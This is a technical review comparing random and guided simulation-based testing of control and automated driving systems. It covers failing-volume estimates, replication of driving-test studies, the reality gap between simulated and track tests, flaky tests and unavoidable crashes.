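This pattern depends mostly on the failing volume, the share of the scenario space that violates the requirement. If it is 1%, random testing needs 100 tests on average to find a failure. Random test results also provide an estimate of the failing volume. On AT6b, random testing found ten failures in about 4,700 tests, so the volume is about 0.2%, and a limit of 1,500 tests is usually enough to find one. On AT1, 15,000 random tests found no failures, so the volume is below 0.02% with 95% confidence.

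Guided search can sometimes find failures without difficulty even when they occupy only a small part of the input space. On AT1, for example, a search can follow the falling robustness score to the failure, which random testing can't do. Guidance therefore helps most when failures are rare and the score falls as the search gets closer to them.

Part-X, the tool that divides the space into boxes, separately estimates the failing volume for each requirement. Its 95% interval for AT2 in the free format is 9% to 18%. At those rates, random testing should need 6 to 11 tests on average to find a failure, and the measured average was 7.6. The other rows of the table, also for the free format, show whether such predictions hold more widely.

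| Requirement | Part-X's interval for the failing volume | Random tests predicted | Random tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 (engine speed) | 9% to 18% | 6 to 11 | 7.6 |
| AT52 (stay in second gear) | 18% to 90% | 1 to 6 | 4.1 |
| AT53 (stay in third gear) | 2% to 43% | 2 to 41 | 18.6 |
| CC1 (largest gap) | 27% to 83% | 1 to 4 | 10.4 |
| NN (magnet settles) | 48% to 88% | 1 to 2 | 38.6 |
| AT6b (car speed while the engine is slow) | 9% to 29% | 3 to 11 | 251.3 |
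| CCx (all gaps) | 0% | no failures | 338.1, in 7 runs of 10 |

The first three of the seven predictions are right, although the intervals for the two gear requirements are so wide that those two were easy to get right. Chance could explain some of the error in the other four, since an average over ten runs will usually lie between half and 1.7 times the true value. But that variation is too small to explain the error for CC1 or the larger one for AT6b.

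Random testing and Part-X may have filled in the inputs differently, which would give them different spaces. But the results of Part-X's own searches are also inconsistent with its intervals. It needed 19 simulations on average to find its first failure of CC1 and 212 for AT6b. If at least 9% of the AT6b space failed, even uniform draws would find a failure within about 11 tests on average, and Part-X also searches for low robustness. The intervals for these requirements are therefore probably too high. A likely cause is that Part-X's Gaussian processes made wrong predictions about untested scenarios. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyze the intervals in depth.

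### When the input format changes the answer

The input format can matter more than the choice of tool. For the requirement to stay in first gear (AT51), random testing found a counterexample in one run out of ten with the free format. With the fixed format, it found one in all ten runs, after 20.5 simulations on average. The estimated share of inputs that violate the requirement rose from about 0.007% to about 5%, although the gearbox and the requirement were the same. ARIsTEO's success rate also rose, from zero to ten runs out of ten. Sudden jumps in throttle and brake probably make it easier to force a quick gear change.

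For second gear the effect was reversed, and random testing needed an average of 4.1 tests in the free format and 74.1 in the fixed one. A requirement can therefore be called easy or hard to violate only for a given input format.

A fuel-control requirement, AFC27, shows that guided search can easily find failures that occupy almost none of the input space. The requirement says that the error in the air-fuel ratio must settle within a few seconds after the throttle angle jumps from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or the reverse. About 47% of random inputs in the fixed format contain such a jump during the period the requirement covers. Yet random testing found no violation in ten runs, while ARIsTEO needed 5.9 simulations on average to find one and ForeSee needed 2.5.

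The failures may lie at the edge of the allowed range, where optimisers often search but uniform draws almost never land. ARIsTEO's counterexamples had throttle angles so close to the limit of 61.2 degrees that the exported files rounded them up to it, and the checking program rejected them. ConBO-LS, a Bayesian optimisation method, samples 100 inputs before it starts using the results to guide its search. It needed 101.8 simulations on average, so it found failures almost as soon as the guided phase began. Part-X estimated the failing volume at 59% to 73%. That estimate is incompatible with the random results if both used the same inputs, and the checker confirmed none of Part-X's counterexamples for this requirement.

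### What the averages leave out

The competition averages only successful runs, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. On CCx, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations and random testing 397, but ATheNA failed in seven runs and random testing in four. Including failed runs, and assuming they used the full simulation limit, ATheNA took about 3,500 simulations per counterexample and random testing about 1,400.

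The tools also had unequal simulation limits. ConBO-LS had to share 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, so it had as many for all ten gearbox requirements as other tools had for one. Part-X could use 2,000 simulations, and GLLMPro's discarded proposals did not count towards its limit.

ConBO-LS can also get good results with little help from its guidance. On 11 of the 24 requirements, it needed fewer than 100 simulations on average, so most of those counterexamples came from the initial sample. Random testing also succeeded in every run on all 11. The results on AT1 are better evidence for the guided phase, because ConBO-LS succeeded in five runs, after about 1,130 simulations on average.

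Preparation can take longer than the search, and the simulation counts leave out much of that work, including writing ATheNA's scores by hand and choosing FlexiFal's initial data by trial and error. Kundu and colleagues list neural-network training time separately from search time for their own tool. They also say that a fair measure for such different methods is hard to choose, and that success rates in the 2024 competition were nearly the same across tools. The 2026 competition report has no common measure of total computing time. The organisers hope to bring back a ratio of simulation time to total time once they have defined it formally.

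The random testing column is still useful. Random testing needs little or no tuning, so comparisons that leave out tuning effort mostly favour the other tools. A win for random testing despite that is more convincing than a narrow win for a tuned search.

### Seven driving scenarios in CARLA

The competition models run quickly and have clear numerical outputs. Driving simulators are slower, and their tests can involve many road users. Viswanadha and colleagues compared three of VerifAI's samplers on seven scenarios in CARLA: two left turns across traffic, three overtaking manoeuvres and two cases of a pedestrian crossing unexpectedly. Each sampler had 30 minutes per scenario, and each simulation covered up to about 30 simulated seconds. The centre of the ego vehicle had to stay at least 5 metres from the centres of other vehicles.

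The samplers were cross-entropy, the bandit sampler and the Halton sequence. Halton's points are not random, but Viswanadha and colleagues treat them as an approximation of uniform random testing because the choice of each point doesn't depend on earlier results. Cross-entropy found the most counterexamples, the bandit sampler slightly fewer, and Halton the fewest. The counts appear only as bars in a chart, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

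The samplers rank differently on the variety of their tests. In the plots, Halton's tests cover the space evenly, the bandit sampler's are less evenly spread and cross-entropy's bunch together. This supports the bandit sampler as a compromise, but Viswanadha and colleagues judged variety by eye and did not count distinct faults. The overtaking results also need careful interpretation, because even a safe pass in the next lane can count as a violation under the 5-metre rule.

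Running five simulations in parallel allowed 2.7 to 5 times as many tests in the same time. Viswanadha and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals for the share of scenarios that fail, but only for the Halton sampler and not the other two, because the formula assumes uniform random sampling. Halton's evenly spaced points do not strictly meet that assumption either, so its intervals are approximate. The extra tests narrowed the intervals to between 44% and 61% of their original width, about what the 1/√n rule predicts.

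Random testing is well suited to parallel computing. A tester can start a thousand random tests at once, whereas an active sampler needs some results before it can choose better tests. With enough computers, random testing may therefore finish sooner than a guided search that needs a tenth as many simulations.

### A replication that erased the advantage

Studies of driving systems often compare a new method with other guided methods. For example, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two kinds of reinforcement learning on six roads in CARLA. The version that treats each requirement as a separate goal found more violations, and more varied ones, while the version that adds the requirements into a single reward found more severe violations. This comparison helps a tester choose between the two, but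 it does not show that either is better than random testing.

The comparison can be wrong even in a study with a random baseline. In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that MORLOT, which combines reinforcement learning with a search over several requirements, outperformed random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and found that MORLOT did not outperform random testing. They tested TransFuser, a neural-network driving system, on three short routes in CARLA. The tester controlled a car in front, a pedestrian and the weather. The six requirements included staying in lane and avoiding collisions. Each method ran 20 times per route, for four hours each time.

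The problem was a setting in the published code that determines how the software detects violations. The software can use the simulator's collision and lane sensors, but by default it used only the distances between objects. In many collisions, the calculated distance came close to the threshold without crossing it, so the software did not count crashes that random testing had caused. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

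| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, random testing did about as well as MORLOT. There was also no statistically significant difference in the number of requirements violated at least once, which was two to four out of six for both methods. This is strong evidence against MORLOT having an advantage on these routes, because the equal budgets and 20 repetitions make a chance result less likely than in most driving studies.

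This result is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning in general. Giamattei and colleagues suspected that MORLOT's rewards gave contradictory or useless feedback, and that its table of states was too coarse for continuous traffic. They built a new tester with a single goal and a neural network in place of the table. The new tester learned an effective policy in most scenarios and significantly outperformed random testing.

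### How many different faults

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) counted distinct faults as well as violations in the planning software of Baidu's Apollo 7.0. They extracted from Apollo's code the possible changes of driving situation, such as from following a lane to stopping at a stop sign. They combined these changes with movements of another vehicle and used a genetic algorithm to vary the resulting scenarios. In the full campaign, 520 of 20,635 tests produced hazardous behaviour, which they traced by hand to 15 causes.

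The full method, two partial versions and a random baseline each ran for nine hours. The full method found ten distinct faults, while random testing found four and nothing new after the third hour. The version with random inputs and a genetic algorithm found seven faults, as did the version with structured scenarios but no genetic algorithm. A good description of the scenario space therefore helped about as much as the search did, and a tester could combine such a description with random sampling.

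Rare remaining faults would explain why random testing stops finding new faults early. Suppose a system has four faults that cause failures in 2%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.01% of scenarios. In 1,000 random tests, a tester will almost certainly find the first two, but has a 63% chance of finding the third and a 10% chance of finding the fourth. Once the common faults have been found, most further failures come from those same faults.

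A single run is still limited evidence. Even if random testing can find a fault, the chance that it first does so between the third and ninth hour is at most 38%. Kim and colleagues do not report repeated runs, and a second random run might have found five or six faults, or only three.

One fault in Apollo also suggests why a distance-based search may have no advantage in finding some faults. The car could not plan a lane change because the centres of two lanes were 3.88 metres apart on the map, while the software allowed at most 3.8. It stopped without telling the driver why. Bringing another vehicle closer would not help find this fault. A tester needs to try many routes, which random testing can do.

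Liang and colleagues partly tested random choice in their study of PToP by replacing the random starting positions in their KING baseline with ones from a genetic algorithm. This made little difference. The share of tests with a violation was slightly lower on two maps and slightly higher on the other two.

PToP's more elaborate starting positions saved a modest amount of time. On the compact town map, finding the first ten violations took 39.5 tests on average, compared with 45 from random starts. On the highway map, it took 62.5 compared with 73. PToP's violation rate was higher than that of random starts by a statistically significant margin on two of the four maps. All of these tests used guidance after the start, so they do not show how completely random traffic would have performed.

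These results are hard to combine because the studies differ. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) points out that testing methods often use different simulators, scenario spaces and driving systems. Two of the methods it discusses were built for LGSVL, a simulator its developer has discontinued. Drivora puts five testing methods and 12 driving systems into one CARLA framework, and its developers plan to compare them systematically. The comparison would be more informative if it included random testing with the same scenario space, detection rules and computing time.

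### When random testing is the better choice

A sensible default is to start with random tests and switch to guided search if they find no failures. A batch of 299 random tests, about a fifth of a 1,500-test budget, has a 95% chance of finding a failure that occupies 1% of the space. In the competition's fixed format, random testing needed fewer than 75 simulations on average for ten of the 24 requirements, so 299 would almost always be enough for those ten. If every test passes, the tester can put an upper bound of 1% on the failing volume, with 95% confidence, and use the results to build a surrogate.

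The choice of method changes if each simulation is very slow, as with the satellite model, where a surrogate makes sense from the start. It also changes if there is good reason to expect failures to be rare, as with the commercial truck, where 2,000 unguided runs produced no collisions.

Random testing is also a strong choice if the score is flat. On the requirement to stay in third gear, it needed 1.5 simulations on average in the fixed format, compared with 13 for ATheNA and 75 for FlexiFal, which first had to collect data. But if failures are also rare, random testing and guided search may both find none. For example, no tool found a counterexample to the steam-condenser requirement. In such cases, the tester needs a better score or knowledge of the system.

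A Halton sequence or a covering array often gives better coverage than independent random draws, and a misleading score cannot affect either.

Independent random tests are most clearly better than guided search when the tester needs a failure rate. For the hesitating pedestrian, 1,294 uniform tests gave a failure rate of 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 2.9%. A cross-entropy search might have found several hundred failures in the same number of tests, but without importance weights, the fraction of tests that failed would not be a valid estimate of the failure rate.

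## Whether a simulated failure is a real one

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in a simulator. A simulator can produce a failure that would not happen in reality, so that engineers spend time on a fault in the simulator, or it can miss a failure that would. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these false alarms and false confidence. They reviewed 235 studies, of which 76% try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 measure more than one aspect of the gap, such as both the sensor images and the car's behaviour. More realistic images do not guarantee that a simulated test and a real one will have the same result, and the direct way to check is to run the same tests in both.

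### The hesitating pedestrian on the track

Fremont and colleagues did this with the pedestrian who hesitates while a car turns right. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, from laser scans and photographs. They ran the 1,294 simulations described earlier in this copy, and about 2% violated the requirement.

They chose seven tests by hand from plots of these results. F1 and F2 had failed in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had passed, but tests with similar parameters had failed. S1 and S2 had passed, and so had the tests with similar parameters.

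On the track, Apollo drove a Lincoln MKZ with a laser scanner and three cameras, and a motorised platform pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. The platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. The table gives the smallest distance between the centre of the car and the pedestrian, in metres, and a distance of 2.5 metres or less is a violation.

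| Test | In simulation | In each track run | Track violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of tests that had failed in simulation, five were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 24% to 91% for five out of eight and 68% to almost 100% for 14 out of 15.

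If all 23 runs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. But the runs repeat only seven tests, and the evidence is weaker when we count tests instead of runs. Three of the seven tests produced a violation on the track, including both tests that failed in simulation. Chance alone would put both among those three one time in seven.

The experiment also had no control group of randomly chosen track tests. If random tests failed on the track as rarely as in simulation, eight runs would have had only a 15% chance of including a violation, and the five observed would be impressive. But nobody measured how often random tests fail on the track, and the five tests chosen as safe can't be used to estimate it because they weren't chosen at random. The researchers also left out a group of simulated failures with long delays, which the track equipment could not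 easily reproduce. Because they sampled the simulated tests from the scenario's distribution, the result doesn't show whether guided search would find better track tests.

Of the tests that passed in simulation, only M3 resulted in a violation, and it had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven tests. In this case, the failures of tests with similar parameters were a better warning than the simulated distance.

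Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data to find out why the car had behaved unsafely. They attributed four of the six violations to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision followed a perception failure, when Apollo did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues list causes only for the track runs, so a test could have failed in simulation and on the track for different reasons.

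### How far the trajectories differed

Because the dummy was started by hand, it did not always move at the planned time. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. They compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two traces in both space and time. The distance is 1 if two otherwise identical trajectories differ by 1 metre at one point, or if one runs 1 second late throughout.

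The average distance between the track run and its simulations ranged from 5 to 11. If the distance were small enough, a guarantee from simulation would also hold on the track, but these distances were far too large, since even S2, the safest of the seven tests in simulation, passed by only 3.45 metres.

A measure averaged over the whole trajectory gave smaller gaps, between 0.9 and 1.4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. In the simulator, Apollo also would not drive from the real car's starting position, so the researchers had to shift that position slightly.

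A simulator's errors in what the car sees and in how it moves may not matter equally. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to separate the two with a small model car on indoor tracks. They ran matching tests in four ways: entirely in simulation, with the real car receiving simulated sensor data, with virtual obstacles inserted into real sensor data, and entirely in reality.

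In tests with a model car indoors, some failures did not carry over from one setting to another, and differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in movement. Putting virtual obstacles into real sensor data reproduced the real failures best. This is encouraging for testers who want real sensor data without real collisions, although the results may not hold for a full-sized car on a road.

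### When the same test gives different results

The five simulations of each track run also differed from one another by Skorokhod distances of about 1 to 4. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or the connection between the two programs. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the test or the system.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of flakiness for a small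 mobile robot, including rounding in the physics calculations, variation in the neural network's running time, and delays in messages between programs.

A search that runs each scenario only once tends to collect failures that rarely recur. Suppose 1,000 scenarios each have a 1% chance of failing on any given run. Running each one once would produce about ten counterexamples, but rerunning those ten scenarios would probably reproduce none of the failures.

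Rerunning failures solves this problem, but discarding every test with mixed results goes too far. The 2022 study removed its flaky tests from its dataset. On the track, F1 failed in two runs out of four and F2 in three out of four, so a rule that a test must always fail would have rejected both, including the one that ended in a collision. A car that hits a pedestrian in one run out of four is still dangerous, so it is better to report how often a test fails than to label it pass or fail. Fremont and colleagues suggest that highly variable results may mean the driving software is too sensitive to small changes.

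### Asking more than one simulator

Rerunning a test in the same simulator does not reveal errors that the simulator makes every time, but running it in a different simulator may. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a 70-metre road with three bends on which the same lane-keeping network left its lane in two simulators and stayed in it in a third. They also cite Borg and colleagues, who tested a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators and found that the safety violations were inconsistent between them.

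Their tool, MultiSim, runs every scenario in two simulators during the search. A genetic algorithm favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre of its lane in both simulators, the two results are similar, and the road differs from earlier ones. (The later SimFusion tool also predicts whether simulators will agree, but uses the prediction to save time.)

The experiments covered three lane-keeping systems (DAVE-2, ViT and TCP) and three simulators (BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity). To check a failure, Sorokin and colleagues ran it five times in the simulator the search had not used, and counted it as valid only if the car left its lane all five times.

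The best pair of simulators depended on the driving system. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the checked failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 26% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP and 55% for DAVE-2. A developer with a new system would not know beforehand which pair to use.

Single-simulator searches had lower validity rates on average, but the comparison favours MultiSim. Its failures had already occurred in two simulators before the check, while a failure from a single simulator still had to occur in both of the others. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure. For DAVE-2, the best pair did not find significantly more valid failures than any single simulator, so its main advantage was fewer false alarms. The pair also used about 40% of the search budget before finding its first valid failure, compared with 22% to 26% for the single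 simulators. For TCP, BeamNG and Udacity together did find more, and they found the first one sooner.

Sorokin and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which tests the two simulators would disagree on, and skipped those tests. This raised the average number of valid failures from about four to eight for TCP with BeamNG and Donkey, but made little difference for the other two systems.

None of these tests involved a real car, so a failure that appears in more than one simulator still may not occur in reality. Donkey and Udacity both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share some errors. Confirming a failure in a second simulator is worthwhile before booking a test track, but it can't replace testing there.

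### Crashes that no car could avoid

A simulated failure can also be perfectly realistic and still reveal nothing wrong with the car. If another vehicle swerves across the road two metres ahead, any car will hit it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most methods for generating critical scenarios ignore what the car is physically able to do, and therefore reject sound systems. They call this false rejection, and support the argument with figures from earlier studies:

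| Source of the scenarios | Accidents | Not attributable to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 79% |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 32% |
| CARLA's public competition, random starting positions | 104 | 24% |
| Other cars controlled by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 6% to 37% |

These figures are a serious problem for any study that reports only the number of crashes. However, they show who was at fault, not whether the crash was avoidable. A driver who runs a red light is to blame, but an alert driver coming the other way may still have time to brake. The highest figure also comes from random starting positions, with other cars that never slow down. Unavoidable crashes therefore result from how the tester lets other road users behave, and random testing does not prevent them.

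Li and colleagues also describe the opposite error, false acceptance, in which the ego vehicle passes a test by luck. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If one starts more than 10 metres further away than the other, they never collide, even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car. Li and colleagues therefore want tests in which the ego vehicle has to change its speed.

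For simple conflicts, they calculate the hardest test that the car can still pass. The ego vehicle has to cross the path of an arriving vehicle that has priority, then stop behind a stationary vehicle on the far side. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the crossing point at 5 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 6, and the speed limit for the arriving vehicle is 15 metres per second. Treating the vehicles as points, the calculation has three steps:

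1. At full acceleration, the ego vehicle reaches the crossing point after about 2.6 seconds, travelling at 10.2 metres per second.
2. In that time, the arriving vehicle covers 39 metres, so it must start at least that far away.
3. From 10.2 metres per second, the ego vehicle needs about 9 metres to stop, so the stationary vehicle must be at least that far beyond the crossing point.

If either vehicle is closer, the ego vehicle should wait, which it can do because it can stop in about 2 metres from its starting speed. If the arriving vehicle is more than 60 metres away, the ego vehicle can cross first without changing speed, so the test is too easy. The informative tests are those in between. The calculation works because there are only two other vehicles and their movements are fixed. It would be much harder for a busy junction where road users react to each other.

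### Rational and determinate autopilots

Testing the hardest passable case saves effort only if passing it implies passing easier cases. Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if it meets this condition. For example, a rational autopilot that crosses safely ahead of a vehicle 40 metres away also does so when the vehicle is 50 metres away.

They tested eight open autopilots at merges, lane changes, and junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. Apollo, Autoware, CARLA's built-in autopilot and LGSVL's autopilot have separate modules for tasks such as planning. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end AI systems. Five of the eight were not rational:

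| Autopilot | Share of tests in which it did worse than in a harder test |
|---|---|
| Apollo | 3.9% unsafe at lane changes; 12.7% needlessly cautious at merges |
| InterFuser | 1.7% unsafe at merges; 3.8% at lane changes |
| MILE | 7.3% unsafe at traffic lights |
| Transfuser | 4.2% unsafe at merges |
| LMDrive | 4.9% unsafe at merges |

The other three did not necessarily behave well. Autoware, for instance, never completed a lane change, so it could not be irrational there. The eight autopilots failed most often near the limit of what was possible, when a car tried to cross first and did not have time. At junctions with yield signs, seven of them failed this way in 48% to 72% of tests.

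Some decisions changed for no good reason. LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited when the researchers added another car 10 metres behind the first. In earlier tests, an autopilot could pass in one position on the map and fail after the researchers rotated the whole scene, even though every distance and speed stayed the same.

Another requirement is determinacy, which means that an autopilot that passes a test would also pass if started from any point along the way. None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL's was when braking. In one test, CARLA's autopilot started at 5 metres per second and crossed safely ahead of an arriving vehicle. After 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres away. In a new test started from exactly those values, the autopilot accelerated more gently and crashed. Similarly,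 Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started at that speed than when it had slowed to that speed from 30.

Some of the irrational failures may come from how the tests define a starting point. Two cars with the same position and speed can differ in their acceleration, or in what their software has stored from the previous few seconds. Some failures might also come from flaky tests, so the rates of 2% to 7% would be more convincing if each test were run several times.

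Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot give strong safety guarantees unless developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate. This is a good reason not to assume that a car is safe between the tests it has passed, but it does not invalidate the counterexamples. Failures in easy situations are a reason to sample widely as well as search near the limit. At the rates of unsafe behaviour in the table, uniform random testing over the same set of tests would need about 40 to 175 tests for a 95% chance of finding an irrational failure.

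### Filtering the failures

The simplest response to false rejection is to check whether each crash was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks at the last two seconds before impact. It counts the collision as avoidable if, at any moment it samples, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

```
v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5
```

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and 6.5 is the assumed maximum braking. At 10 metres per second, this distance is 9.2 metres. The formula has no reaction time, and a car that takes half a second to react covers another 5 metres at that speed, so the filter will label some hopeless cases avoidable. The paper itself calls the result weak evidence that a scenario exposes a weakness the developer can correct.

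*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) keeps a collision only if both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other road user in at least 90% of the frames during the last three seconds. Such a visibility filter has to depend on what was visible to the sensors rather than on what the driving software recognised. Otherwise it would discard crashes like the one at GoMentum, where the fault was Apollo's failure to detect the pedestrian.

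Some evidence suggests that search can produce mostly avoidable accidents. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that an ideal driving system could have avoided more than 90% of its generated accidents by acting about two seconds before impact. A real system might avoid fewer, but the result is compatible with the high shares of accidents caused by other drivers, since many such accidents are still avoidable. Repeated runs can provide more direct evidence that a failure was avoidable. The real car passed three of the eight track runs of F1 and F2, so it could clearly handle roughly that situation.

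Testers can also restrict the scenarios before the search begins. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) bases the movements of other cars on a model learned from real traffic. It discards starting situations where the ego vehicle never moves faster than 1 metre per second, since a nearly stationary car has little chance of getting out of the way.

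Searching for likely failures has a similar effect, but a likely crash can still be unavoidable. Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine truck collisions from their diffusion-based method to be unavoidable. Limiting the search to likely failures therefore works best when combined with a check that each failure could have been avoided.

### What practitioners think of these methods

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked people who develop and test automated driving at an unnamed carmaker what they needed from research. The practitioners proposed 12 questions, and five of the practitioners rated the questions for importance. Two questions about testing end-to-end driving systems scored highest, at 4.4 out of 5. A question about how to validate simulators and manage the gap between simulation and reality scored 4.2.

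Song and colleagues selected 17 papers for the top two questions and presented them to 21 practitioners. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, and only one was about how to argue that testing is complete.

The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant. They especially liked CCTest, an earlier method by Li and colleagues that computes the hardest manageable scenarios, because differences between systems are clearest near the limits of safety. They said the company already used techniques similar to subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo. An experiment in which a printed T-shirt confused a driving system also seemed realistic to them, because they had seen cars fail to detect pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

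They were more doubtful about methods that aim only to break requirements. One example is MORLOT, the reinforcement-learning method that did no better than random testing in a replication. They found its scenarios hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic. They also questioned whether changing individual pixels produces images that a real camera would record.

The practitioners' main technical concern was the number of dimensions. Even simple driving situations need many parameters, and they said it was often unclear which ones a study had included and how its search handled the rest. The GoMentum experiment avoided this problem because it had only three parameters, few enough for the researchers to choose track tests from a plot. With thirty, they would have needed another way to choose, and two simulated failures would have represented far less of the parameter space.

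Another obstacle was that many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its tools cannot freely search or modify. Methods that chain several models and simulators are also hard to fit into an existing test process. The practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing methods, because they could not tell from separate papers which method would work best for them.

These are one company's opinions about summaries of papers, and the company did not try out the methods for the study. Still, its practitioners asked what level of coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it and how it relates to safety, and a longer list of counterexamples would not answer those questions.
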